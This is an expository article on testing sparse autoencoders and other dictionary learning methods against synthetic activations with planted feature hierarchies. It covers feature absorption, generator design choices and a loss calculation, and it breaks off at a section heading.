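# Testing dictionary learning methods on synthetic activations with planted feature hierarchies

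## What a planted feature hierarchy is and why it is used

A planted feature hierarchy is a set of invented features, arranged in trees, that researchers mix into artificial data to test methods for interpreting neural networks. These methods try to break each vector of numbers inside a network into a few meaningful parts. The results are hard to check for a language model because nobody has a list of the true parts. With artificial data, the experimenters know which features they put in, so they can train a method on the vectors alone and then count the features it found, missed or merged.

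### Activations, features and superposition

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers holds a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). That vector is the activation. Its single coordinates seldom mean anything tidy. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, remarked that in large language models a neuron rarely matches one clean concept. Many researchers therefore work with another unit, the feature, and suppose that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. The activation is then a weighted sum:

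$$a = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots + c_N d_N$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $c_i$ is its strength on this input. Most strengths are zero on any given input, and a feature "fires" when its strength is nonzero. The assumption that activations have this form is called the linear representation hypothesis. The network can detect a feature, such as the presence of a comma, through nonlinear computation, but the activation vector must be a sum of the feature directions weighted by their strengths.

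A 768-dimensional space has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap, and reading off one feature picks up a little of the others. This is tolerable when features are rare, because overlapping features then seldom fire together. Elhage and colleagues showed this with small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features fired often, the network represented only the two most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

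### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. It has two steps. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, they are

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

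The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant offset, takes one weighted sum for each learned unit, called a latent, and passes the results through a function $\sigma$ that sets most of them to zero. The vector $f$ records how strongly each latent fires. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction that it adds in proportion to its firing, and the sum $\hat{a}$ should be close to the original $a$. The columns together are called the dictionary, and each column is called an atom.

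A latent has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. In a good solution, both correspond to the same feature. Many failures with feature hierarchies happen because the two can correspond to different features.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(f) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

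The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $\mathcal{S}$, penalizes latents for firing, with weight $\lambda$. The third is optional and gives a training signal to latents that have stopped firing. No term includes the true features, so the hope is that the sparse description of the activations with the lowest loss will use them.

Several SAEs share these equations and differ in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 SAE uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and penalises the sum of the latents' activations. This penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active, which later designs try to avoid. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and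 directly penalises the number of active latents. The average of this number over inputs is called the L0. All four are flat SAEs, meaning that they don't order or rank their latents.

### Parents, children and what an SAE does to them

Concepts are not flat. Every comma is a punctuation mark, and plenty of punctuation marks are not commas. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, turned this into a definition with no semantics in it: two features form a hierarchy when one implies the other,

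$$\text{child fires} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{parent fires},$$

while the parent can also fire without the child. "Comma" is the child here and "punctuation mark" the parent. Chain such implications together and the result is a tree. Several trees side by side make a forest.

The definition depends only on when features fire, so a hierarchy is easy to plant, but the definition is a little too broad. A feature that fires on every input counts as a parent of every other feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) point out in *Feature Hedging* that the decoder's constant offset behaves like such a feature. Critics of using implication alone have proposed adding a condition on reconstruction before calling two latents parent and child. The problem is milder in planted data because the experimenter chooses the parents.

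Flat SAEs handle hierarchies badly in a few characteristic ways. One is feature splitting, where a larger SAE replaces a smaller SAE's broad latent with several narrower ones, such as latents for commas, periods and question marks in place of one for punctuation marks. Splitting can be harmless. For example, an SAE with separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l is still easy to interpret.

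Absorption is worse because it is harder to notice. The SAE still has a sensible-looking latent for the parent, but that latent doesn't fire when a certain child does. The child's latent now includes the parent's direction as well as its own, because training favors one active latent over two. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, that fired on words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" supplied the first-letter information. Someone who had looked only at the examples where the first latent fires most strongly would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

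Hedging happens when the SAE has too few latents to represent all the features. A latent then mixes in parts of other features that are positively or negatively correlated with its own, because this lowers the average reconstruction error. Correlation between features is enough to cause hedging, so a hierarchy causes it too. Hedging gets worse as the SAE gets narrower, while absorption gets worse as it gets wider, so changing the width alone reduces one problem but worsens the other.

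### Why a language model cannot serve as the answer key

We can only say that a latent has absorbed a feature if we know what the latent should have done. Spelling supplies the labels for first letters, but most of what a model represents has no labels, so researchers use proxies: how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how well people or other models can describe its latents, and how well a latent predicts a concept named in advance. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) gives this lack of known features as the reason success is so hard to measure.

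The proxies can be badly misleading. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Agreement between training runs is a better sign, but still an imperfect one. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data with 512 planted features in 256 dimensions. Latents that appeared in two separately trained SAEs tended to match planted features better, with a correlation of 0.625. But the two SAEs also agreed closely on a cluster of latents, about 15 per SAE in some runs, that resembled none of the planted features. On a real model, with no planted list to check against, these latents would have been mistaken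 for real features.

A network trained on the moves of chess games has some known features, because it has to keep track of the board and the state of the board is known exactly. Shi and colleagues describe tests in which the best dictionaries reached a coverage score of 0.48 for board properties, against 0.98 for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the right answers. The network may also represent other things, so a latent that matches no board property may be a mistake or a real feature missing from the list.

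In a planted tree, the experimenter generates the feature directions, so each learned atom can be compared with each true feature by the angle between them. The experimenter also samples the firings, and so knows which latents should be active on every input. Both matter for studying absorption, because a parent latent can have a perfect decoder direction and still fail to fire on a tenth of the inputs where it should. Comparing directions alone would miss these failures.

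The other advantage is that an experimenter can change the hierarchy while holding everything else fixed. In the toy model of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, four perpendicular features fire independently, and an SAE with four latents recovers them all. The second feature is then restricted to firing only when the first does, while its overall rate stays at 5 percent and nothing else changes. Absorption appears only in that pair, and the SAE still recovers the other two features perfectly. Superposition cannot be the cause, because the four directions do not overlap. No experiment on a language model can isolate the hierarchy like this, because an experimenter cannot remove relationships such as commas being a kind of punctuation.

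This sort of control requires care. In a large experiment reported in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), nesting a feature under a parent also cut its frequency from 1 in 32 inputs to 1 in 1,024. As Plascencia acknowledges, the experiment therefore can't separate any effect of nesting from an effect of rarity.

### Where the method comes from

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field described natural images as sparse sums of learned elements, or atoms, to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex, and sparse coding became a standard technique in signal processing. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010) arranged the atoms in a tree and required that a signal use an atom only if it also uses all of that atom's ancestors, which is the same implication as above. They learned dictionaries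 for image patches and text documents under a penalty that enforces this rule. They fixed the tree in advance and built it into the learner, whereas a planted-tree test builds the tree into the data and is used to check whether the learner finds it.

Interpretability researchers began working with artificial features in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues used them to show that superposition occurs. They needed synthetic data, they explained, because they had no ground truth for features. In an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the AI safety company Conjecture then found that a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover planted features from a toy dataset of activations. A 2024 post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, described SAEs that learned combinations of features instead of the individual features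 when the features were not independent. The four-feature absorption model followed in October of that year.

Making the encoder and decoder share their weights eliminated absorption in that toy model. Two months later, Noa Nabeshima published another proposed remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, whose first latents must also reconstruct the input without the rest. A week after that, another group posted *Learning Multi Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, having independently arrived at the same idea and name. The two efforts merged in Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which extended the toy model from a single parent and child to a small tree in 20 dimensions.

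The experiments became larger in 2026. SynthSAEBench plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees. Plascencia worked on a fully specified open problem posed by the mathematician Lionel Levine, training 3,300 SAEs across 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. Of the 2,200 SAEs that had enough latents to succeed, none recovered all 256 features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. In the smaller toy models, by contrast, flat SAEs mostly find the right directions but still fail in recognisable ways.

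### What such a test can answer

Researchers can use a planted tree to answer two questions about a dictionary learning method, though only for the generator they test it on. The most basic is whether the method recovers roots, leaves, or only the features that fire most often. The second is whether absorption affects every parent or mainly those with frequent children, and whether changing the width, sparsity or architecture reduces it.

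It is harder to tell whether the resulting ranking of methods carries over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a lower bound, reasoning that a method that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. That is a sensible default, but there could be exceptions. Generators usually draw feature directions at random, while the networks Elhage and colleagues studied learned regular arrangements, so a method could in principle fail on random directions and still work on learned ones. Success on synthetic data is even less certain to carry over, since real activations may contain things that no generator includes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also uses planted features to check the proxy scores used for language models, on the grounds that an SAE's true quality can be computed only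 on synthetic data.

Papers disagree about whether a larger SAE can fix absorption. In the toy models, a wider SAE allows more absorption, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues concluded from hundreds of real SAEs that changing the size or sparsity would not fix it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive from the linear representation hypothesis that a large enough SAE, at a suitable sparsity, should recover parents and children together. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models and tested three hierarchies, one of them geographical. Recovery at every level peaked at one of the two largest sizes, and some parents whose recovery had declined at intermediate widths were recovered again at larger ones.

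## Building the generator

A generator produces one activation at a time. It picks which planted features fire, gives each a strength, and sums their directions weighted by those strengths, sometimes adding a constant offset. The feature tree constrains only the strengths, because a child's strength must be zero whenever its parent's is. The experimenter chooses everything else, and several of those choices change what a dictionary learning method could reasonably find.

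### Which features fire

The most direct way to enforce a tree hierarchy is to sample features from the root down. Bussmann and colleagues start with a root that is always active and doesn't count as a feature. If a feature's parent is active, they activate the feature with a fixed probability assigned to that edge of the tree. If the parent is inactive, so is the feature. A feature's overall rate is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root. For example, if a parent is active on 20 percent of inputs and the edge to its child has probability 0.25, the child is active on 5 percent.

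The alternative is to sample all the features without regard to the tree and then delete the orphans, meaning the children whose parent did not fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this in SynthSAEBench with a step they call gating:

$$c_{\text{child}} \leftarrow c_{\text{child}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[c_{\text{parent}} > 0]$$

The last factor is 1 if the parent is active and 0 otherwise. If the initial draws are independent, the two procedures give the same data, and the child's sampling probability serves as the edge probability. Gating is easier to combine with other kinds of structure because it only filters features that the generator has already sampled. It is also easier to misread, because the probability set for a child is not the rate at which the child fires. The manual for SAELens, the software library that includes SynthSAEBench, is *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, and it has an example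 with four features, each set to 0.5. Feature 0 is the parent of features 1 and 2, and feature 1 is the parent of feature 3. After gating, features 0 to 3 fire at rates of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125.

Siblings can also be mutually exclusive, as "dog" and "bird" are under "animal". When several exclusive siblings pass the gate on the same input, SynthSAEBench keeps one at random and silences the others. It works from the roots downward because silencing a feature also silences its descendants. In the standard configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, all siblings are exclusive, so an input activates at most one path through each tree. This suits taxonomies better than hierarchies whose siblings can overlap. For example, "name" and "first word of a sentence" are children of "capitalised word", and many words are both.

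Features at the top of the tree can also be mutually exclusive. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) adapts Bussmann's tree into one with 20 features: three parents with three children each, and eight features with no children. The parents fire at rate 0.2 and the childless features at 0.05. These eleven rates add up to 1, and every input has one or two active features, so exactly one of the eleven must fire on each input. Each child fires with probability 0.2 when its parent does, which is 4 percent of inputs. The average input has 1.36 active features.

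Features can also go together without one implying the other, as rain and umbrellas do. SynthSAEBench adds this looser association with a Gaussian copula. For each input, the generator draws one normally distributed number $g_i$ per feature, with correlations between the numbers set by a matrix $\Sigma$. Feature $i$ fires if its number exceeds a threshold:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad \text{feature } i \text{ fires if } g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

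Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, a feature with $p_i = 0.05$ has a threshold of 1.645. Each feature still fires at its own rate, but pairs fire together more or less often than they would by chance.

A full matrix for 16,384 features would have about 268 million entries, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build $\Sigma$ from 25 shared factors, $\Sigma = FF^\top + \text{diag}(\delta)$. They draw the entries of $F$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, which makes the typical correlation between two of the underlying numbers only about 0.05, positive or negative. The tree produces much stronger correlations. For example, the firings of a parent with rate 0.2 and a child with rate 0.05 have a correlation of 0.46. A copula also can't produce a tree by itself, because unless the correlation is perfect, the child will sometimes fire without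 its parent. One variant of the four-feature toy model deliberately allows this, with a child that fires alone 5 percent of the time.

### Nesting also makes features rarer

Gating lowers the child's rate, which is how nesting and rarity became entangled in Plascencia's experiment. The open problem behind it has the label MAIS-O43. Its generator has 256 features and sorts them into 128 candidate pairs. A setting $\gamma$ determines what fraction of the pairs are nested. Every feature $i$ gets an independent coin $B_i$ that comes up 1 with probability 1/32. An ordinary feature fires when its own coin does. In a nested pair, the parent $i$ and the child $j$ fire according to

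$$A_i = B_i, \qquad A_j = B_i B_j$$

so the child needs both coins and fires on one input in 1,024. The training set has $2^{18}$ inputs. An ordinary feature appears in about 8,192 of them, a nested child in about 256.

Nesting also lowers the overall density, from an average of 8 active features per input with no pairs nested to about 4.1 with every pair nested. A difference in recovery along the $\gamma$ axis could therefore also come from the change in sparsity.

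Raising the child's rate back to 1/32 would not help. The child fires only when its parent does, so if both fired at 1/32, they would always fire together and nothing in the data would distinguish them. Raising the parents' rate to, say, 1/8 would avoid this but change the parents too. A cleaner control keeps the parents as they are and compares the nested children with features that fire independently at 1/1,024. Plascencia names a matched-frequency control as a next step. The four-feature toy model avoids the problem because its child still fires at a rate of 0.05 after nesting. The parent fires at 0.25, so the nested child fires on one in five of the parent's firings.

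For large forests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso automate the correction by raising the sampling probabilities in advance. Take a child $i$ with target rate $p_i$ and a parent with rate $p_P$. The first factor undoes the gating, and the second makes up for losses to exclusive siblings:

$$\gamma_i^{\text{hier}} = \frac{1}{p_P}, \qquad \gamma_i^{\text{ME}} = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_P}$$

The sum over the siblings is the expected number of competitors when the parent fires. The generator samples the child with probability $p_i \gamma_i^{\text{hier}} \gamma_i^{\text{ME}}$, capped at 1. In a deep tree, the generator corrects each feature's rate only for its immediate parent, because the parent's own rate is already corrected.

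Suppose a parent fires at rate 0.2 and has four exclusive children, each with a target rate of 0.05. The hierarchy factor is 1/0.2 = 5. Each sibling has a conditional rate of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so three siblings give an exclusion factor of 1.75. The sampling probability is 0.05 × 5 × 1.75 = 0.4375. To find the rate that results, note that when the parent fires, at least one child passes with probability $1 - (1 - 0.4375)^4$, and each of the four is equally likely to win:

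$$0.2 \times \frac{1 - 0.5625^4}{4} \approx 0.045$$

That is 10 percent below the target. Without the exclusion factor, the sampling probability would be 0.25 and the true rate would be about 0.034, nearly a third below the target.

The gap remains because four exclusive children at 0.05 each need a total rate of 0.2, which is the parent's entire firing rate. The generator could hit the target exactly only by sampling every child with probability 1, and then the parent would never fire alone. With the current correction, the parent fires alone in 10 percent of its firings, compared with 32 percent without the exclusion factor. Correcting the children's rates therefore removes inputs where the parent fires alone, which are the inputs a method could use to learn that the parent is a separate feature.

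Many child features in SynthSAEBench-16k must fire less often than specified. The target rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a feature's rank, and features fill the trees level by level, so most children have four to five times their parent's rank and a target of 40 to 50 percent of the parent's rate. Four mutually exclusive children can't each fire on 40 percent of their parent's firings. SAELens warns that full compensation may be impossible when children are exclusive, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their formulas as approximate, partly because they ignore the correlations from the copula. Anyone who analyses results by firing rate should measure the rates from samples rather than read them from the configuration.

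### How strongly they fire

The simplest option is to give every active feature the same strength, which is 1 in the basic four-feature model. Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, uses an earlier version of Bussmann's tree in 30 dimensions and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Costa and colleagues draw strengths from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and the MAIS-O43 generator draws them uniformly between 1 and 2. In SynthSAEBench-16k, the mean strength falls from 5.0 for the first feature to 4.0 for the last, and each feature has its own spread. The activations have an average length of 28, which matches layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model.

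Constant strengths favor absorption the most. If parent and child always fire at strength 1, every input with the child contains the same sum, $d_{\text{parent}} + d_{\text{child}}$, and a single atom in that direction reconstructs it perfectly. If the two strengths vary independently, the sums spread over a plane, and no single atom can reconstruct them all exactly.

SynthSAEBench has an option that partly counteracts this. It multiplies the child's strength by $c_P / m_P$, where $c_P$ is the parent's strength on this input and $m_P$ is the parent's average strength. If a parent with mean strength 5 fires at 6, a child drawn at 4.5 ends up at 5.4. The rationale is that a golden retriever feature should be strong when the dog feature is strong, which is a plausible guess about real networks. The scaling also makes the two strengths rise and fall together, so the sum of the two features stays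 closer to a single direction. The option is on in SynthSAEBench-16k, so measuring how much it contributes to absorption would require running the benchmark with it off.

The relative strength of parents and children also affects which features a method learns first. A feature that fires with probability $p$ at strength $c$ contributes about $pc^2$ to the average squared length of the activations, and so to the error if a method ignores it. A commenter on Nabeshima's post gave the example of a parent with probability 0.3 and strength 2, which contributes 1.2, and a child with probability 0.15 and strength 10, which contributes 15. A method that first learns the direction that most reduces error would learn that child before its parent. The trees of Bussmann, Costa and SynthSAEBench keep parents and children at similar strengths, so parents contribute more because they fire more often. Such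 data may therefore be easier than a real model's activations for methods that depend on learning general features first.

### Where the directions point

Orthogonal directions are the right choice for isolating absorption, as in the four-feature model, but they need at least one dimension per feature.

Larger generators draw random directions and accept some overlap. The MAIS-O43 generator uses a single fixed draw of 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from random directions and then run 100 steps of gradient descent to push them apart. They measure the overlap that remains by finding each feature's closest neighbour and averaging the cosines:

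$$\rho_{\text{mm}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} |d_i^\top d_j|$$

Zero means that all the features are orthogonal. SynthSAEBench-16k has a value of about 0.15. The same calculation for random directions gives about 0.37 for MAIS-O43, so its features are much more crowded even though there are far fewer of them. The overlap depends far more on the dimension $D$ than on the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso approximate $\rho_{\text{mm}}$ as $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, which is too low for their own benchmark (0.11) but scales correctly. Four times as many dimensions halve the overlap, while a hundred times as many features raise it only slightly. They estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, with roughly 2,000 dimensions, would overlap about as much as the features in their benchmark.

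Random directions take no account of the tree. A child is no closer to its parent or its siblings than to anything else. Costa and colleagues wanted directions that reflect the hierarchy, and they took the idea from work by Park and colleagues on hierarchical concepts in language models, which found that parents and children tend to occupy orthogonal subspaces while concepts at the same level overlap. They call the property conditional orthogonality. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of feature $i$ in the tree, then

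$$d_i^\top d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

and features at the same level may have any angle between them. To build such a dictionary, Costa and colleagues start with 20 orthogonal directions in 20 dimensions and mix each one with its siblings:

$$d_i \leftarrow (1 - \varepsilon)\, d_i + \varepsilon \sum_{j \neq i} d_j$$

They then rescale each direction to length 1. With three siblings and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the cosine between siblings is about 0.23. Parents and children stay exactly orthogonal because the mixing never crosses levels.

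Exact conditional orthogonality uses up dimensions quickly, because each level needs its own subspace and the dimensions of these subspaces can't add up to more than those of the whole space. In the 20-feature tree, the eleven top-level features and nine children fit exactly. A forest with thousands of features would have to confine all its superposition to within levels, and none of the large generators does this. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal across levels anyway, but they are just as close to orthogonal within levels, so they can't be used to test whether a method handles similar siblings.

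The small toy models all assume that features fire at a roughly fixed strength and that their directions are mostly orthogonal. *Broken Latents*, a study of feature co-occurrence in SAEs, acknowledges these assumptions as a limitation. A network would violate the first if it used weak firing to signal uncertainty, and the second if it arranged a set of features in a circle.

### How many features, dimensions and latents

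Before any hierarchy is added, two ratios determine how hard the task is: features per dimension and active features per dimension. The first controls superposition. It is less than 0.1 in the four-feature model, which uses 50 dimensions, 1 in the trees of Bussmann and Costa, 4 in MAIS-O43, and about 21 in SynthSAEBench-16k. This ratio is misleading on its own because only the features active on a given input interfere with each other. SynthSAEBench-16k has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, or 4 percent, while MAIS-O43 without nesting has 8 in 64, or 12 percent. A variant of the four-feature model adds mild superposition by placing ten features in nine dimensions, where each has a cosine of about 0.1 with every other.

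The number of features per latent controls hedging. The small toy models give the SAE one latent per feature, which removes the problem but is unrealistic, since nobody knows how many features a language model has. The MAIS-O43 grid uses 128, 256 and 512 latents for its 256 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features, arguing that SAEs for language models are always too narrow. Having fewer latents than features makes the benchmark more realistic but its results harder to interpret. A latent might mix a parent with its children because of the tree, or because each latent has to cover four features on average, and telling these apart requires a second run with more latents.

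Computing time is the main limit on the generator's size. SynthSAEBench-16k generates about 300,000 activations per second on one high-end GPU, so 100 million take about five minutes. With a million features, the rate falls to 7,000 per second and 100 million take about four hours.

The experimenter also chooses the shape of the forest. SynthSAEBench-16k has 128 roots and four children per node down to a depth of three, which gives 128 + 512 + 2,048 + 8,192 = 10,880 features in trees. The other 5,504 belong to no tree and act as a built-in comparison group. A deeper variant has two children per node and goes down six levels.

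### Two meanings of "child"

In every generator described so far, the child's direction is an increment. An input with a comma contains the punctuation direction plus a separate direction for whatever makes commas different from other punctuation. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the other convention, where the child's vector already contains the parent:

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

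Here $v$ is the parent direction, $r_i$ is what is peculiar to child $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the child differs from the rest of its family. All of these directions have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Each of the $K$ children fires independently with probability 0.3, in 64 dimensions. If $k$ children fire on an input and $S$ is the set of them, their vectors add up to

$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i$$

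In the hierarchical Bernoulli generator, the parent direction $v$ appears whenever any child fires, and its strength equals the number of children that fire. The generator does not sample the parent separately.

The right-hand side of the equation also describes an increment generator with a parent of strength $k$ and children of strength $\alpha$. The two generators produce identical activations, so the activations can't be used to determine which dictionary is correct. If children are increments, the correct dictionary is $v, r_1, \dots, r_K$, and an input with one active child should use two latents. If children contain the parent, the correct dictionary is $u_1, \dots, u_K$, and the same input needs only one latent. An atom that points along $u_i$ therefore counts as absorption in the first case and as perfect recovery in the second.

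The difference can change how a method is judged. The cosine between $u_i$ and $r_i$ is $\alpha / \sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$, or 0.71 when $\alpha = 1$. At that value, a dictionary that found every $u_i$ exactly would score 1 for its children if the answer key used $u_i$, but 0.71 if it used $r_i$. Terminology also differs. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for a dictionary that keeps the parent $v$ and drops the children, which is the opposite of what Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues meant by the word. The increments $r_i$ satisfy conditional orthogonality, but the full vectors $u_i$ do not, because each has a component along $v$.

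An experimenter can make the two keys distinguishable by letting the parent fire alone and varying the strengths. Because latents can't fire negatively, an SAE with atoms $v$ and $u_i$ can produce $c_p v + c_c r_i$ only if $c_c \le \alpha c_p$. A stronger child would require subtracting some of the parent. Inputs with a weak parent and a strong child therefore favour the increments $r_i$, but a generator with constant strengths never produces such inputs.

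Nabeshima left open whether an SAE trained on the toy tree should learn the specified features at all, and commenters on the post discussed the question. If a parent has two exclusive children, each with probability 0.4 when the parent fires, the data form three clusters: parent alone, parent with the first child, and parent with the second. One commenter thought a dictionary could reasonably have one latent for the whole group and one for each cluster, even though these aren't the planted directions. Another replied that an SAE should learn the true features at least where they are known, since otherwise there is little reason to trust it on a language model. The second view is the workable one for a test that compares latents with planted features, but only if the generator produces inputs that favour those features over the cluster latents.

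### The main generators side by side

All the generators in the table start from a tree or a set of pairs that the experimenter specified by hand. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) instead proposes a hierarchy generated by a random process. It uses clusters that form when points link at random, at the threshold where very large clusters appear. The clusters' sizes follow a power law, and known mathematics describes their structure. Each data point also has a target value, generated by variables that form a taxonomy, so the result is a task for a network to learn rather than a ready-made set of activations.

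| Generator | Dimensions | Features | Firing rates | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-feature model (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues) | 50 | 4, including one parent–child pair | Parent 0.25; the other three 0.05 | Orthogonal |
| Tree of Bussmann and colleagues | 20 | 20 | Set by edge probabilities; 1.23 active on average | A distinct direction for each feature |
| Tree of Costa and colleagues | 20 | 20: 3 parents, 9 children, 8 without children | Parents 0.2; children 0.2 given the parent; childless 0.05 | Orthogonal across levels, adjustable overlap between siblings |
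| Hierarchical Bernoulli generator (Zhang and colleagues) | 64 | $K$ children that share one parent direction | Each child 0.3, independently | $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, with $v$ and all $r_i$ orthogonal |
| MAIS-O43 (Plascencia) | 64 | 256, in up to 128 nested pairs | 1/32; nested children 1/1,024 | Random, one fixed draw |
| SynthSAEBench-16k (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | 768 | 16,384, of which 10,880 in 128 trees | Targets from 0.4 down to 0.0005; 34 active on average | Random, then pushed apart; $\rho_{\text{mm}} \approx 0.15$ |

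## Predicting which dictionary the training objective prefers

A generator's inputs are fully specified, so one can calculate the loss of any proposed dictionary without training an SAE. If an absorbing dictionary has a lower loss than the dictionary of true features, an SAE that successfully minimises its loss will not learn the true features. The calculation takes a few lines for one parent feature and one child feature.

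### One parent and one child

Suppose the parent direction $a$ and the child direction $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature fires at strength 1. The forum post *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* uses "animal" as the parent and "elephant" as the child. An elephant produces the input $a + b$, a cat or dog produces $a$, and a volcano produces an input with neither direction. No input contains $b$ without $a$.

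The true dictionary is $\{a, b\}$. The absorbing dictionary is $\{a, (a+b)/\sqrt{2}\}$, where the division keeps the second atom at length 1. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them:

| Input | L1 cost, true | L1 cost, absorbing | L0 cost, true | L0 cost, absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a + b$ | 2 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$ | 2 | 1 |

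If the child fires with probability $p$, absorption lowers the average L1 loss by

$$\lambda p\,(2 - \sqrt{2}) \approx 0.586\,\lambda p$$

and the average L0 loss by $\lambda p$. (The L1 penalty also pulls the coefficients slightly below their exact values, which changes the saving only by a term in $\lambda^2$.) The four-feature model has $p = 0.05$, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained on it with $\lambda = 0.00003$, so the saving is less than a millionth per input. That is enough to decide the matter, because no other term in the loss pulls the other way.

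Merging features into one atom can lower the L1 penalty even without a hierarchy. When atoms have length 1, the activations needed to reconstruct an input exactly have an L1 norm at least as large as the input's length, and an SAE reaches this minimum when one atom points in the input's direction. The penalty therefore favors an atom for any common combination of features. Independent features are protected from merging because each also occurs without the other. If $b$ fired alone, the absorbing dictionary could only approximate it with $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, at a squared error of 1/2. In the four-feature model before nesting, $b$ fires without $a$ on 3.75 percent of inputs and with it on 1.25 percent, and full absorption would lower the training loss only if $\lambda$ were above 1. Nesting removes the inputs where $b$ fires without $a$, so absorption no longer adds any reconstruction error.

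The same calculation applies to hierarchies with exceptions. If 5 percent of the child's firings happen without the parent, full absorption gives a lower loss than the true dictionary only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.045. Below that value, tilting the child atom slightly towards the parent still lowers the loss, because the sparsity penalty falls in proportion to the tilt while the reconstruction error grows only with its square.

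Adding a third latent would not help in the strict hierarchy. Given the atoms $a$, $b$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, the sparsest code for an elephant still uses the merged atom, and $b$ never fires. The two-latent dictionary also has as many latents as features, so hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trace to the reconstruction error of SAEs with too few latents, cannot explain the merging.

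Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prove a version of this result that says something about training as well. They connect the two dictionaries by a continuous path with a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The child's decoder direction is $b + \delta a$ and the parent's encoder row is $a - \delta b$. Reconstruction is perfect at every $\delta$, and the expected L1 cost is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

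where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features fire and $p_{10}$ that the parent fires alone. Their saving is 1 per joint input, not 0.586, because they let the child's atom grow to length $\sqrt{2}$, and a longer atom needs a smaller coefficient. If the atoms keep length 1, the cost of a joint input is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls the whole way from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. An SAE that somehow started at the true dictionary could slide into absorption with its loss falling at every step.

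An L0 penalty leads to the same endpoint, but the penalty stays constant until $\delta$ reaches 1, because both latents fire on joint inputs at every smaller $\delta$. At $\delta = 1$, only one fires. TopK has no penalty, so its result should depend on the budget. The two dictionaries tie if the budget covers every active feature. When the budget is tight, absorption frees one latent on each joint input to reconstruct something else.

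### The encoder that absorption needs

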